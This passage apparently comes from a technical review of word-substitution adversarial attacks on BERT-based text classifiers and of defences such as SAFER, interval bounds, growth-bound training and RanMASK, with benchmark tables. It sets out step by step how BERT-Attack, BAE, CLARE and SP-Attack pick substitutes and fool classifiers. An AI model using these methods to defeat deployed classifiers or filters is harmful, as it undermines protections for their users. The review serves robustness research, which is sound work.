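Two other defences, DNE (Zhou et al., 2020) and ASCC (Dong et al., 2021), use the listed vectors but give no certificate. Bouri and Saoud describe both as adversarial training inside the convex hull of a word's vector and those of its synonyms. Adversarial training means training a classifier on examples altered to mislead it. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the vectors, with no negative weights.

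In the invented example, the hull is the triangle with "good", "fine" and "decent" at its corners. It leaves out the empty corner of the box at (0.7, 0.4), so the lowest score in the hull is 1.3, the true minimum for the listed words. "Pleasant", which interval bounds covered by accident, is also outside the hull on which these methods train. It is at (0.9, 0.3), and the triangle reaches only v = 0.22 at u = 0.9. "Solid" is outside both the box and the triangle.

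Most points in the triangle do not correspond to any word, but they let a program move in small steps, each raising the loss a little, and so find a difficult point quickly. It could not do this if it had to jump straight from "good" to "fine". Jia and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that this type of training could work for text if continuous regions replaced the separate word vectors.

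Training on difficult points in the hull proves nothing about the points it missed, but it may reduce accuracy less than interval training does. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, a convolutional network on IMDB had 89.7% accuracy on unaltered reviews with no defence, 84.8% with ASCC and 81.7% with interval training.

### The incentive to rely on words without substitutes

Worst-case training gives a word more weight if the attacker isn't allowed to replace it. Suppose a favourable review contains the words "excellent" and "Kubrick". "Excellent" adds 2.0 to the positive score, but only 0.5 if the attacker replaces it with the worst word on its list. "Kubrick" has no listed substitutes and adds 1.0, because most reviews in the training data that mention him are favourable. "Excellent" therefore adds twice as much as "Kubrick" in the original text but half as much in the worst case. Training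 to minimise the worst-case loss pushes the classifier to rely more on the director's name.

In the interval method, a word without substitutes has a box of zero width and adds no uncertainty to later layers. SAFER may create a similar incentive to rely on such words. Ye and colleagues train the classifier on randomly altered copies of the text, in which any word with synonyms may change. Words without synonyms are more dependable clues because they stay the same in every copy.

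Jia and colleagues deleted the words outside their vocabulary for this reason, but they kept the 24,389 words inside it that have no neighbours. The training objective treats both kinds of word the same, so the incentive must apply to both. This doesn't establish how strongly a trained classifier responds to the incentive, because many of the words they kept may be rare or unrelated to sentiment.

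Jia and colleagues report no test of this. A fairly simple test would be to hide every word without neighbours and compare how much accuracy a certified classifier and an ordinary one lose. If the certified classifier lost clearly more, that would be evidence that it had learned to rely on those words. Attacking both classifiers only at those positions would show whether an attacker could exploit that reliance.

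The answer matters because attacks that take words from a language model can propose a replacement for any word, including one whose synonym list is empty. If certified classifiers rely on such words, training for the guarantee makes them more vulnerable at the positions where the guarantee allows no change. Until this is tested, it remains a plausible risk.

### Growth bounds in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on certificates avoids part of this problem. In July 2025, Bouri and Saoud introduced the Growth Bound Matrix (GBM), which limits how sensitive a network's outputs are to its inputs. Entry Mᵢⱼ of the matrix is at least as large as the steepest slope of output i with respect to input coordinate j, anywhere in the range of possible inputs. If a swap changes coordinate j by δⱼ, then

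change in output i ≤ Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + …

For the invented score 2u − v, the entries are 2 and 1. Replacing "good" with "pleasant" changes each coordinate by 0.1, so the score can fall by at most 0.3, from 1.8 to 1.5. Replacing it with "solid" changes each coordinate by 0.7, so the bound allows a fall of 2.1, to −0.3, and gives no certificate.

This inequality applies to any replacement whose vector is close enough to the original, whether or not the replacement is on a list, so it covers "pleasant" because of its distance and not by accident. The training penalty is the sum of the matrix entries. For the convolutional network, it depends only on the network's weights, so it gives no advantage to words without substitutes. But the set that Bouri and Saoud want to certify comes from a list, which gives each word up to eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the GloVe vector space.

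The tests covered convolutional networks and BiLSTMs, which are pairs of LSTMs that read a text in opposite directions, on IMDB and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. They also covered BERT and S4, a newer type of network that reads text in sequence, on IMDB alone. With the defence, BERT's accuracy under the attack by Jin and colleagues was 90.6%, compared with 10.3% without it. S4 remained much weaker, at 52.6% against the same attack.

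The paper's headline figure is 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, about 16.7 points above interval training. Both numbers match results under PSO, an attack that takes substitutes from the HowNet dictionary. Under PSO, the BiLSTM's accuracy was 84.3% after growth-bound training and 67.6% after interval training. The paper measures only accuracy on unaltered texts and accuracy under attack, so the 84.3% is not a certified accuracy.

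The BiLSTM has a further gap because Bouri and Saoud calculate the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction. That step takes one word and a summary of everything read before it. A limit on this step alone does not show how far a swap in the middle of a review could change the summary.

*S-GBT*, which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, uses the same list and also limits curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. Its inequality is the one above plus a further term for curvature:

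change in output i ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

where Tᵢⱼₖ limits the curvature of output i in coordinates j and k. Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter certified robustness. But the first sum is already a valid limit by itself, and the second sum is never negative. For the same network and the same matrix, adding it can only make the guarantee weaker. Any benefit must come from what the extra penalty does to the network during training.

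For a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy", 23.4 points above the earlier method. This too is accuracy under the PSO attack, and they count only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The same network labels just 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly. The figures for the earlier method are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which describes a random sample of test texts and does not mention excluding any. The last column of the table below multiplies the new results by accuracy on unaltered texts to make the two methods more comparable.

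| Classifier and data | GBM: unaltered texts | GBM: under PSO | S-GBT: unaltered texts | S-GBT: under PSO, as reported | S-GBT: under PSO, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

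The conversion is approximate because it assumes that the 1,000 attacked texts are typical of those the classifier gets right. If the 2025 figures refer to all sampled texts, the newer method is worse in all four cases. Neither paper answers the question for its own list, because neither reports the share of test texts where the bound is small enough to rule out every listed swap.

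## How attacks use a masked language model to pick substitutes

BERT-Attack (Li et al., 2020) uses two versions of BERT. One, fine-tuned to label texts, is the classifier under attack. The other is the original masked language model, which supplies the substitutes. The attacker can read the classifier's scores but has no access to its internal workings.

### BERT-Attack step by step

The attack begins by ranking the words of the text. It hides one word at a time and submits the result to the classifier:

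influence of word i = score for the correct label on x − score for the correct label on x with word i hidden

The attack then works down the ranking from the most influential word, up to a set share of the text. The order makes a large difference. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9%. When Li and colleagues took the words in random order, accuracy fell only to 20.2%, and with the least influential words first, to 27.2%.

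To get candidates, the attack runs BERT on the original text and records the K most probable words at every position. BERT can make these predictions for visible words as well as hidden ones, and at this stage every word is visible. According to its own paper, BERT-Attack hides words only when ranking them by importance. However, *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a rival attack called CLARE, describes BERT-Attack as "mask-then-infill", which would mean hiding a word and filling the gap.

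The attack leaves the word visible to steer BERT towards words with a related meaning. If it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well propose "dog". Hiding the words one by one would also require a separate run of BERT for each of them.

BERT splits rarer words into fragments. For a word with t fragments, the attack takes K candidates for each fragment and forms all Kᵗ combinations, which comes to 110,592 for a three-fragment word when K is 48. BERT scores the combinations by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model, and the attack keeps the best K. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp restaurant reviews to 5.1% with this step and 7.1% without it, so fragments are of some use to an attacker even though they have no place on a counter-fitted list.

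Next, the attack filters the candidates. It drops stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms found in a dictionary from the counter-fitting work of Mrkšić and colleagues. It has no antonym filter for news topics, and "dog" would pass both filters as a substitute for "cat" because the two are not antonyms. Li and colleagues therefore also use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into a vector. They discard an altered text if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is too low.

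The attack tries the remaining candidates for the top-ranked word one at a time. If one changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score of the correct label and moves on to the next word. It never returns to an earlier word, so it can miss combinations that would have worked, but it took only 16 seconds to attack an IMDB review, compared with 42 seconds for TextFooler (the attack by Jin and colleagues) and 43 minutes for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

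### What BAE and CLARE do differently

BAE, the attack by Garg and Ramakrishnan, masks the word it wants to replace and uses BERT to generate 50 candidates. BERT predicts these from the surrounding words alone, so the filters have to remove more unsuitable candidates. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. If several candidates change the label, BAE picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. It generates new candidates at every step from the text as altered so far.

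BAE can insert words as well as replace them. It turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises" by insertion alone, and a BERT classifier labelled the result negative. The inserted words put the text outside B(x), however complete the synonym list is. On IMDB, BAE reduced BERT's accuracy from 85% to 46% by replacing words, to 31% by inserting them, and to 16% by doing both at the same positions.

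CLARE uses a compact version of RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT. At each position, it can replace the word, insert a word after it, or merge it with the next word. A merge might turn "cybersecurity chief" into "chief". CLARE works out all these changes on the original text, then applies the most damaging first, with at most one change per position.

CLARE accepts a word as a candidate if RoBERTa gives it a high enough probability in the gap and the altered passage remains similar enough to the original, so the number of candidates varies. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives the two thresholds as 0.005 and 0.7. Since probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can pass the first threshold at any position.

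An experiment with CLARE suggests that the language model makes the altered texts read better but lowers the attack's success rate. Li, Zhang and colleagues removed the probability threshold and drew candidates at random from the vocabulary, keeping only the similarity check. On AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, the success rate rose from 79.1% to 95.7%. The perplexity of the altered texts nearly doubled, from 86.0 to 162.8, and their similarity to the originals fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

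### Candidate sources and similarity limits

TextFooler and PWWS look up their candidates in fixed sources. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, then takes up to 50 of a word's nearest counter-fitted neighbours. It keeps those that are the same part of speech and leave the whole text similar enough to the original. Like BERT-Attack, it then substitutes greedily. The filters sometimes let through a word with the wrong sense. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the attack changed "shows" to "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other".

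*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. PWWS orders its swaps by combining each word's influence on the classifier with the change in the classifier's probabilities when the word is swapped. The version of PWWS in TextAttack, a library of attack programs, doesn't change stop words or change any word twice, but it sets no similarity limit.

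The settings in use can differ from the published ones. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran all four attacks with TextAttack and listed the limits that applied:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Candidates per word | Similarity limits as published | Limits in the tests by Hauser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
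| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | Up to 50 | Word: 0.7. Sentence: a limit without a stated value | Word: 0.5. Sentence: 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet | The word's WordNet synonyms | None, according to Hauser and colleagues | None |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, with the word visible | K, without a stated value (48 in the 2021 tests) | Sentence: a limit without a stated value | Sentence: 0.2 |
| BAE | BERT, with the word hidden | 50 | Sentence: 0.8 | Sentence: 0.936 |

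A result "against TextFooler" or "against BAE" can therefore refer to noticeably different attacks. The sentence limit seems to matter most. BERT-Attack and BAE draw nearly the same number of candidates from the same model, yet in the 2021 tests BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of AG News items and BAE on 14.3%.

### Three ways of leaving the list

TextFooler takes 50 neighbours for each word from the same type of vectors as most defenders' lists, whereas Jia and colleagues list at most eight. TextFooler also accepts more distant neighbours. If all vectors have length 1, the defenders' Euclidean distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.875, while TextFooler's minimum is 0.7 or 0.5.

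A defender can close this gap by copying the attacker's settings. TextFooler's neighbours depend only on the original word, and its other checks can only remove candidates, so a list of 50 neighbours at the same threshold would contain every word it can use. But with 33 replaceable words, going from eight substitutes each to 50 would increase the certified set from about 3 × 10³¹ variants to about 2 × 10⁵⁶, and many of the added words would be poor synonyms.

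PWWS often picks substitutes that aren't on a counter-fitted list because it takes its synonyms from WordNet. A defender could add the WordNet synonyms to the list, since they don't depend on context either. PWWS also swaps names for similar names, according to a course summary of the PWWS paper (Alshahrani, 2022). These swaps are harder to cover because a synonym list normally has no entries for names.

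A masked language model's candidates depend on the whole sentence, while a synonym table's depend only on the word. In the invented sentences "The film was poor" and "The family was poor", a table gives the same substitutes for "poor" both times. BERT might propose "terrible" and "weak" in the first sentence and "hungry" and "homeless" in the second. The word therefore has no fixed substitute set S(w) under BERT, and combining its candidates from every possible sentence would produce a list containing a large part of the vocabulary.

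BERT-Attack still has a set S(x,i) for each position of a given text. It draws its candidates from the original text, so they stay the same however many words it has already swapped. A defender who knew the attacker's version of BERT and its settings could compute the same sets in advance, but guessing the wrong version would produce different sets.

Even that is impossible with BAE, because the candidates change after each substitution. Suppose the original sentence is "The film was poor". To replace "film", BERT would fill the gap in "The … was poor", perhaps with "soil" or "visibility". If BAE has already changed "poor" to "terrible", BERT instead fills the gap in "The … was terrible", perhaps with "storm" or "pain". (These candidates are invented, and the similarity filter might well reject them.) The words allowed at one position depend on what BAE did at another, as in the original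 attack by Alzantot and colleagues, so there is no fixed S(x,i).

Attacks that use contextual candidates can also replace words whose synonym lists are empty. TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" in a news item about the American government's cybersecurity chief because the word was not in its vocabulary. CLARE's candidates included "security", "surveillance" and "encryption". On AG News, 64% of the words CLARE replaced were nouns, probably because a few characteristic nouns reveal the topic of a news item.

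Hauser and colleagues also ran the attacks while requiring the cosine similarity between the original word and its substitute in the counter-fitted vectors to be above 0.5. This is much looser than the 0.8 threshold in the synonym table of Ye and colleagues, but it still cut BERT-Attack's success rate against an undefended BERT classifier from 79.4% to 20.7% on AG News, and from 93.5% to 49.5% on short Yelp reviews. For PWWS, the rates fell from 65.0% to 16.4% and from 92.2% to 33.3%. So on AG News, roughly three quarters of BERT-Attack's successes needed at least one substitute that didn't meet this requirement. Many of those substitutes are probably not synonyms, since human raters in the same study mostly judged that the attacks' substitutes did not keep the meaning.

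Researchers have since begun to use large language models to write adversarial texts, as in *Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* (2025). If an attacker asks such a model for substitutes, its output depends on the prompt as well as the sentence, and may differ between runs. A defender would then have trouble reproducing the attacker's candidates, let alone listing them beforehand.

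### What BERT-Attack achieved in 2020

Li and colleagues attacked undefended BERT classifiers on 1,000 test texts from each collection and compared their results with TextFooler's:

| Texts | Accuracy before the attack | Under BERT-Attack | Words changed | Under TextFooler | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 12.8% |
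| IMDB reviews | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 22.0% |

The two attacks were about equally successful, but BERT-Attack changed fewer words. Given the average lengths of the texts, it changed six or seven words in a Yelp review or news item and nine or ten in an IMDB review or fake-news article. It also worked on classifiers other than BERT, reducing an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB from 89.8% to 10.2%.

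Substitutes proposed by BERT may be less effective against a classifier that is also built from BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this as the reason TextFooler sometimes did more damage to a BERT classifier than BAE's replacements did. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect the same. When they ran CLARE with BERT instead of RoBERTa, its success rate on AG News hardly changed, but it had to alter 8.3% of the words instead of about 6%.

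Li and colleagues claimed that their altered texts were fluent and kept the meaning. To support this, they had three judges evaluate 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two collections. On IMDB, the judges' majority label was right for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. The average grammar score fell from 3.9 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, and the average meaning score fell from 4.1 to 3.9. On MNLI, where a single word can decide whether one sentence follows from another, the judges' accuracy fell from 90% to 70%.

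These ratings are weaker evidence than they look. The unaltered reviews scored only 4.1 for meaning, so the score can't simply measure how close a text is to its original. In a review of about 200 words, judges can also get the sentiment right without noticing that one or two substitutions are wrong. One example in the paper changes "I highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", which few readers would call fluent. Li and colleagues concede in their conclusion that BERT's candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

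### How often one changed word is enough

On short texts, these attacks often need only a single change. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted the changes in successful attacks on an undefended BERT classifier in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, published in *Expert Systems* in 2025. They used AG News, which averages 43 words per item, and MR, a collection of short film reviews averaging 32 words. The "all texts" columns show the share of correctly classified texts that were successfully attacked with a single change, calculated by multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that had one change.

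| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: successes with one change | AG News: all texts | MR: success rate | MR: successes with one change | MR: all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |

In CLARE, the one change may be an insertion. Xu and colleagues mention that inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier mistake business news for technology news.

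None of these attacks was designed to succeed with a single change, so Xu and colleagues built SP-Attack, which always replaces exactly one word. It first estimates, for every word in the classifier's vocabulary, how many texts would change label if that word replaced one of theirs. It then tries the 50 most effective words at every position of a new text and collects up to 50 versions that change the label. It picks the version that best combines fluency with similarity to the original.

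SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of AG News items and 93.5% of MR reviews, counting only altered texts with a sentence similarity above 0.8. Human judges found that 87% of its altered AG News texts and 93% of its altered MR texts kept their original label, slightly more than for CLARE or TextFooler. The substitutes come from the classifier's own vocabulary, although the paper's subtitle refers to large language models. The attacker also needs the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input, to find the 50 words. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the words once and leak them to others.

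They also measured the weakness by trying every word in the vocabulary at every position, ignoring meaning and fluency. This took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News alone. They found that 95% of the words could change the label of at least 6.5% of the AG News items and 12.4% of the MR items. The top 0.1% of words could change 38.7% of the AG News items and 49.4% of the MR items.

Nearly all of SP-Attack's candidate texts lie outside B(x), even though texts with fewer changes are normally more likely to stay within a defender's list. The attack has about 2,150 candidates for an average news item, all made with the same 50 words, and a word from such a small set will rarely be a listed synonym of the word it replaces.

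## How defended models fare against substitutes outside their list

Training on listed synonyms may make a classifier depend less on any single word, which would also help it resist substitutes the defender never listed. Testing this requires attacking defended classifiers with substitutes from a source other than the defender's list.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compares eleven defences, all built on BERT, in a benchmark called TextDefender. None of the defences may use the attacker's synonym list.

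### The rules of the benchmark

The benchmark also restricts the attacks. An attacker may try up to 50 candidates per word and may change up to 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review. That allows about 13 changes in an average news item of 44 words and about 21 in an average review of 208 words. The altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original. The attacker may query the classifier 50 times per word of text, or about 2,200 times for an average news item.

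The attacks take their synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, except for BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from BERT as usual. The defences that need a synonym list use one built from ordinary GloVe vectors.

The two lists still have a lot in common. Li, Xu and colleagues report that 69.7% of the words in the defenders' list are in the attackers' vocabulary, and that for those words the attackers' list includes 73% of the defenders' synonyms. The containment condition depends instead on the share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders listed, which could be much lower. If a defender listed, hypothetically, ten synonyms for a word and seven of them were among the attacker's 50, the attacker would still have 43 unlisted substitutes.

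### List-based and list-free training compared

DNE and ASCC train on points between a word's vector and those of its listed synonyms. SAFER classifies copies of a text in which words are randomly replaced with others from its list. FreeLB (Zhu et al., 2020) uses no list. At each training step, it shifts the word vectors slightly in a direction that raises the loss, repeats this several times and trains the classifier on the results. PGD-K is an older method of the same type.

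The table gives the percentage of texts that each classifier labelled correctly. The attack figures come from 1,000 texts per collection, so chance alone could explain a gap of about four points between two defences.

| Defence | Synonym list? | AG News: unaltered | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: unaltered | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
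| None | – | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| DNE | yes | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | yes | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | yes | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| PGD-K | no | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | no | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | no | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
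| RanMASK | no | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

All three list-based defences did better than undefended BERT, even when BERT proposed the substitutes, so some of their resistance extends beyond the list. But on AG News, FreeLB did about as well or better without a list. Under BERT-Attack, DNE was 1.5 points behind FreeLB, SAFER 4.6 and ASCC 11.2. Under TextFooler, SAFER and FreeLB were practically level, and the other two were about three points behind. Learning from synonyms gave DNE and ASCC no measurable advantage over FreeLB, which shifts the word vectors in arbitrary directions.

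The results on IMDB are less one-sided. Under BERT-Attack, SAFER kept 38.5% and FreeLB only 21.7%, but SAFER's synonym list may not be the reason. SAFER averages its scores over many random copies of the text. RanMASK does too, but it makes its copies by hiding random words and needs no synonyms, and it kept 36.0%. Li, Xu and colleagues also attribute the robustness of these two defences to the averaging. Under TextFooler, however, SAFER was 17.5 points ahead of RanMASK. One possible explanation is that averaging helps against any substitute, while the list adds protection against the counter-fitted synonyms it partly covers. The two defences differ in too many other ways to confirm this from the table.

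SAFER scored 39.5% under TextFooler, less than half of the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues claimed as a minimum for this attack. This result doesn't contradict the certificate, because the benchmark used a different synonym list and averaged the scores of 16 copies instead of taking a vote over 5,000.

FreeLB++, the benchmark authors' own variant of FreeLB, removes the small limit that FreeLB places on the total shift of the vectors. The shift can then be as large as the number of steps times the step size, with 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. On AG News, this raised accuracy under TextFooler by about 20 points, to 51.5%, but accuracy under BERT-Attack went from 43.9% to 41.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. On IMDB, accuracy under BERT-Attack rose by 18 points. A defence that does well against counter-fitted synonyms may therefore gain nothing against BERT's suggestions, and this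 can vary between datasets.

Results for adversarial data augmentation, which adds texts from a known attack to the training data, varied similarly. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack was 42.9% on AG News but only 7.4% on IMDB, barely higher than that of undefended BERT.

### What the attacker's list is worth to a defender

Li, Xu and colleagues then gave the list-based defences the attacker's own synonyms and ran TextFooler on AG News again:

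| Defence | Accuracy with its own list | Accuracy with the attacker's list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 46.6% |
| DNE | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ASCC | 28.2% | 39.0% |

The gains of 11 to 16 points suggest that much of what earlier papers reported for these defences depended on access to the attacker's list. All three did better than FreeLB when they had the list, but none clearly did without it.

However, the experiment changed both the list's match to the attack and its quality. The attacker's list is also better because counter-fitting removes most antonyms, and training a classifier to treat opposites alike could well do harm under any attack. The comparison therefore probably overstates the value of the match itself. Repeating it under BERT-Attack would help separate the two effects, because the counter-fitted list would still be better but would not match the attack.

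### How voting misleads a greedy attack

Zeng and colleagues, who developed RanMASK, compared it with SAFER on AG News. They gave SAFER the synonym table that TextFooler uses, so the table contained TextFooler's substitutes but presumably lacked most of BERT-Attack's. They also included DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos.

Both defences classify many copies of a text and have to combine the results. They can count one vote per copy, or they can add up the raw scores that the classifier gives each label. The choice made an enormous difference to accuracy under attack:

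| Classifier | Combined by | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | – | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| SAFER | voting | 78.6% | 63.4% | 78.4% |
| SAFER | summing scores | 26.1% | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | voting | 68.6% | 63.0% | 77.1% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | summing scores | 13.2% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | voting | 51.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
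| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | summing scores | 47.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% |

This happens because these greedy attacks keep a change only if it lowers the score of the correct label. In an invented example, a classifier uses three copies of a sports story, and "sports" leads the next-best label by 3.0, 2.5 and 2.8 points. The attacker swaps a word, and the leads shrink to 1.9, 1.2 and 0.4. If the classifier sums the scores, the attacker sees the average lead fall from about 2.8 to about 1.2 and keeps the swap. If the classifier counts votes, the result is three votes to none both before and after, so the attacker discards the swap even though it brought the classifier close to an error.

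SAFER's votes are nearly always unanimous. Zeng and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 when all copies of a text get the same label. The average was 0.006 for SAFER and 0.587 for RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden. With 100 copies per text and natural logarithms, an average of 0.006 is roughly equivalent to one text in nine having one copy with a different label and the rest having none. An attacker who sees only the vote shares therefore gets almost no information to guide the attack.

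The results for typing errors support this explanation. A synonym table contains no misspellings, yet SAFER with voting did as well against them as against the synonyms in its own table. RanMASK's results also support it. With 5% of the words hidden, RanMASK can guarantee its answer only if almost no words are changed. Yet with voting, its accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6%, higher than that of the version that hides 90% and has a much stronger guarantee. When the scores were summed instead, the 90% version did better.

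Voting still helps a defender somewhat, because it forces an attacker to work from the final labels alone, which takes more effort. Zeng and colleagues expect voting to help in deployed systems, but they recommend summing for research because it shows more of a defence's real weakness. They also say that SAFER's accuracy would drop significantly under an attack that changes several words at a time, since such an attack doesn't depend on each change showing progress.

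SAFER's resistance to unlisted words is hard to judge from these results. Its certificate applies to the voting version, whose accuracy of 63.4% under BERT-Attack is an upper bound from a search that had little information to guide it. The 29.0% comes from a better search, but on the version that sums scores, which has no certificate. By the summed scores, which may be the fairer guide, SAFER gained 20.5 points over undefended BERT against substitutes from its own list and 12.7 points against those BERT proposed. This is consistent with part of the protection carrying over, although the two attacks also differ in other ways.

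In the benchmark paper, Li, Xu and colleagues also give 78.6% for SAFER with voting, next to their own 31.8% for summing. The success rate they report for the attack on the voting version, 17.6%, is inconsistent with their own accuracy on unaltered text but consistent with the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues measured. The 78.6% therefore seems to come from the experiment with the shared table, so the two numbers would differ in the synonym list as well as in the use of voting or summing.

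### Confident classifiers that only look robust

A classifier doesn't need to vote to hide its weaknesses from an attacker. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, got a similar effect from one ordinary classifier by changing how it reports its confidence. Classifiers usually turn the raw score l of each label c into a probability like this:

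P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

The sum runs over all labels i, and T, the "temperature", is normally 1. Changing T never changes which label comes first. Suppose a swap reduces the correct label's lead from 3 to 2. With two labels and T = 1, that label's probability drops from 95% to 88%, which an attacker can easily see. With T = 0.1, the probability stays above 99.999999%.

When Raina and colleagues made a classifier extremely confident in this way, its accuracy on unaltered film reviews necessarily stayed at 89.0%. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler, but only from 31.4% to 37.7% under BAE. The classifier was still exactly as fragile as before, and an attacker can remove most of the apparent gain by rescaling the probabilities. Some training methods accidentally produce the same extreme confidence, which can make a defence look more robust than it is.

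Their experiments also compare list-based and list-free training without this distortion. Under BAE, ASCC kept 33.6%, PGD-K 33.7% and FreeLB 32.5%, against 31.4% without a defence. The texts were different and the model, DeBERTa, was newer, but the synonym list again gave no visible advantage against BERT's substitutes. Under TextFooler, ASCC did slightly worse than no defence.

### RanMASK under BERT-Attack

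RanMASK doesn't depend on where a substitute comes from, so BERT-Attack should be no harder for it to resist than other attacks, but its results vary widely. Zeng and colleagues built it on RoBERTa for four datasets, including SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs like those in MNLI.

| Texts | Words hidden | Undefended RoBERTa | RanMASK, summing scores | RanMASK, voting |
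|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 41.1% |
| SST-2 | 30% | 6.2% | 9.5% | 11.4% |
| IMDB | 30% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| SNLI | 15% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

With summed scores, the gain is large only on IMDB. It is about three points on AG News and SST-2 and almost nothing on SNLI. A news item still contains clues to its topic when most of its words are hidden, but a short review's verdict may depend on one or two words, and hiding those removes the evidence the classifier needs.

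On SST-2, Zeng and colleagues also tried making RanMASK hide words more often when a language model rated them improbable in context, since an attacker may have put them there. With voting, this doubled accuracy under BERT-Attack, from 11.4% to 22.8%. The gain was about as large as under TextFooler, even though BERT-Attack chooses words that BERT rates as probable, which one might expect to defeat this method.

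### Changing only the source of the words

TextFooler and BERT-Attack differ in their filters and how they rank words, as well as in their sources of substitutes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, came closer to testing the effect of the source directly. They wrote two versions of one attack, A2T. Both rank words by the classifier's gradients and apply the same checks on part of speech and sentence similarity, but one takes its substitutes from counter-fitted vectors and the other from BERT.

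They then trained classifiers on texts altered by the counter-fitted version and attacked them with both. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against BERT classifiers:

| Texts | Counter-fitted words: ordinary training | Counter-fitted words: A2T training | BERT's words: ordinary training | BERT's words: A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% | 12.7% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20.9% | 13.2% | 37.7% | 33.2% |
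| Yelp | 25.4% | 11.5% | 47.1% | 42.5% |
| SNLI | 53.3% | 15.6% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

Training reduced the attack's success rate by 37% to 71% when the attack took its substitutes from the source used in training, but by only 2% to 20% when it took them from BERT. For RoBERTa classifiers, the reductions were 35% to 83% and 3% to 15%. This is the clearest evidence available that resistance learned from one source of synonyms carries over only weakly to contextual substitutes.

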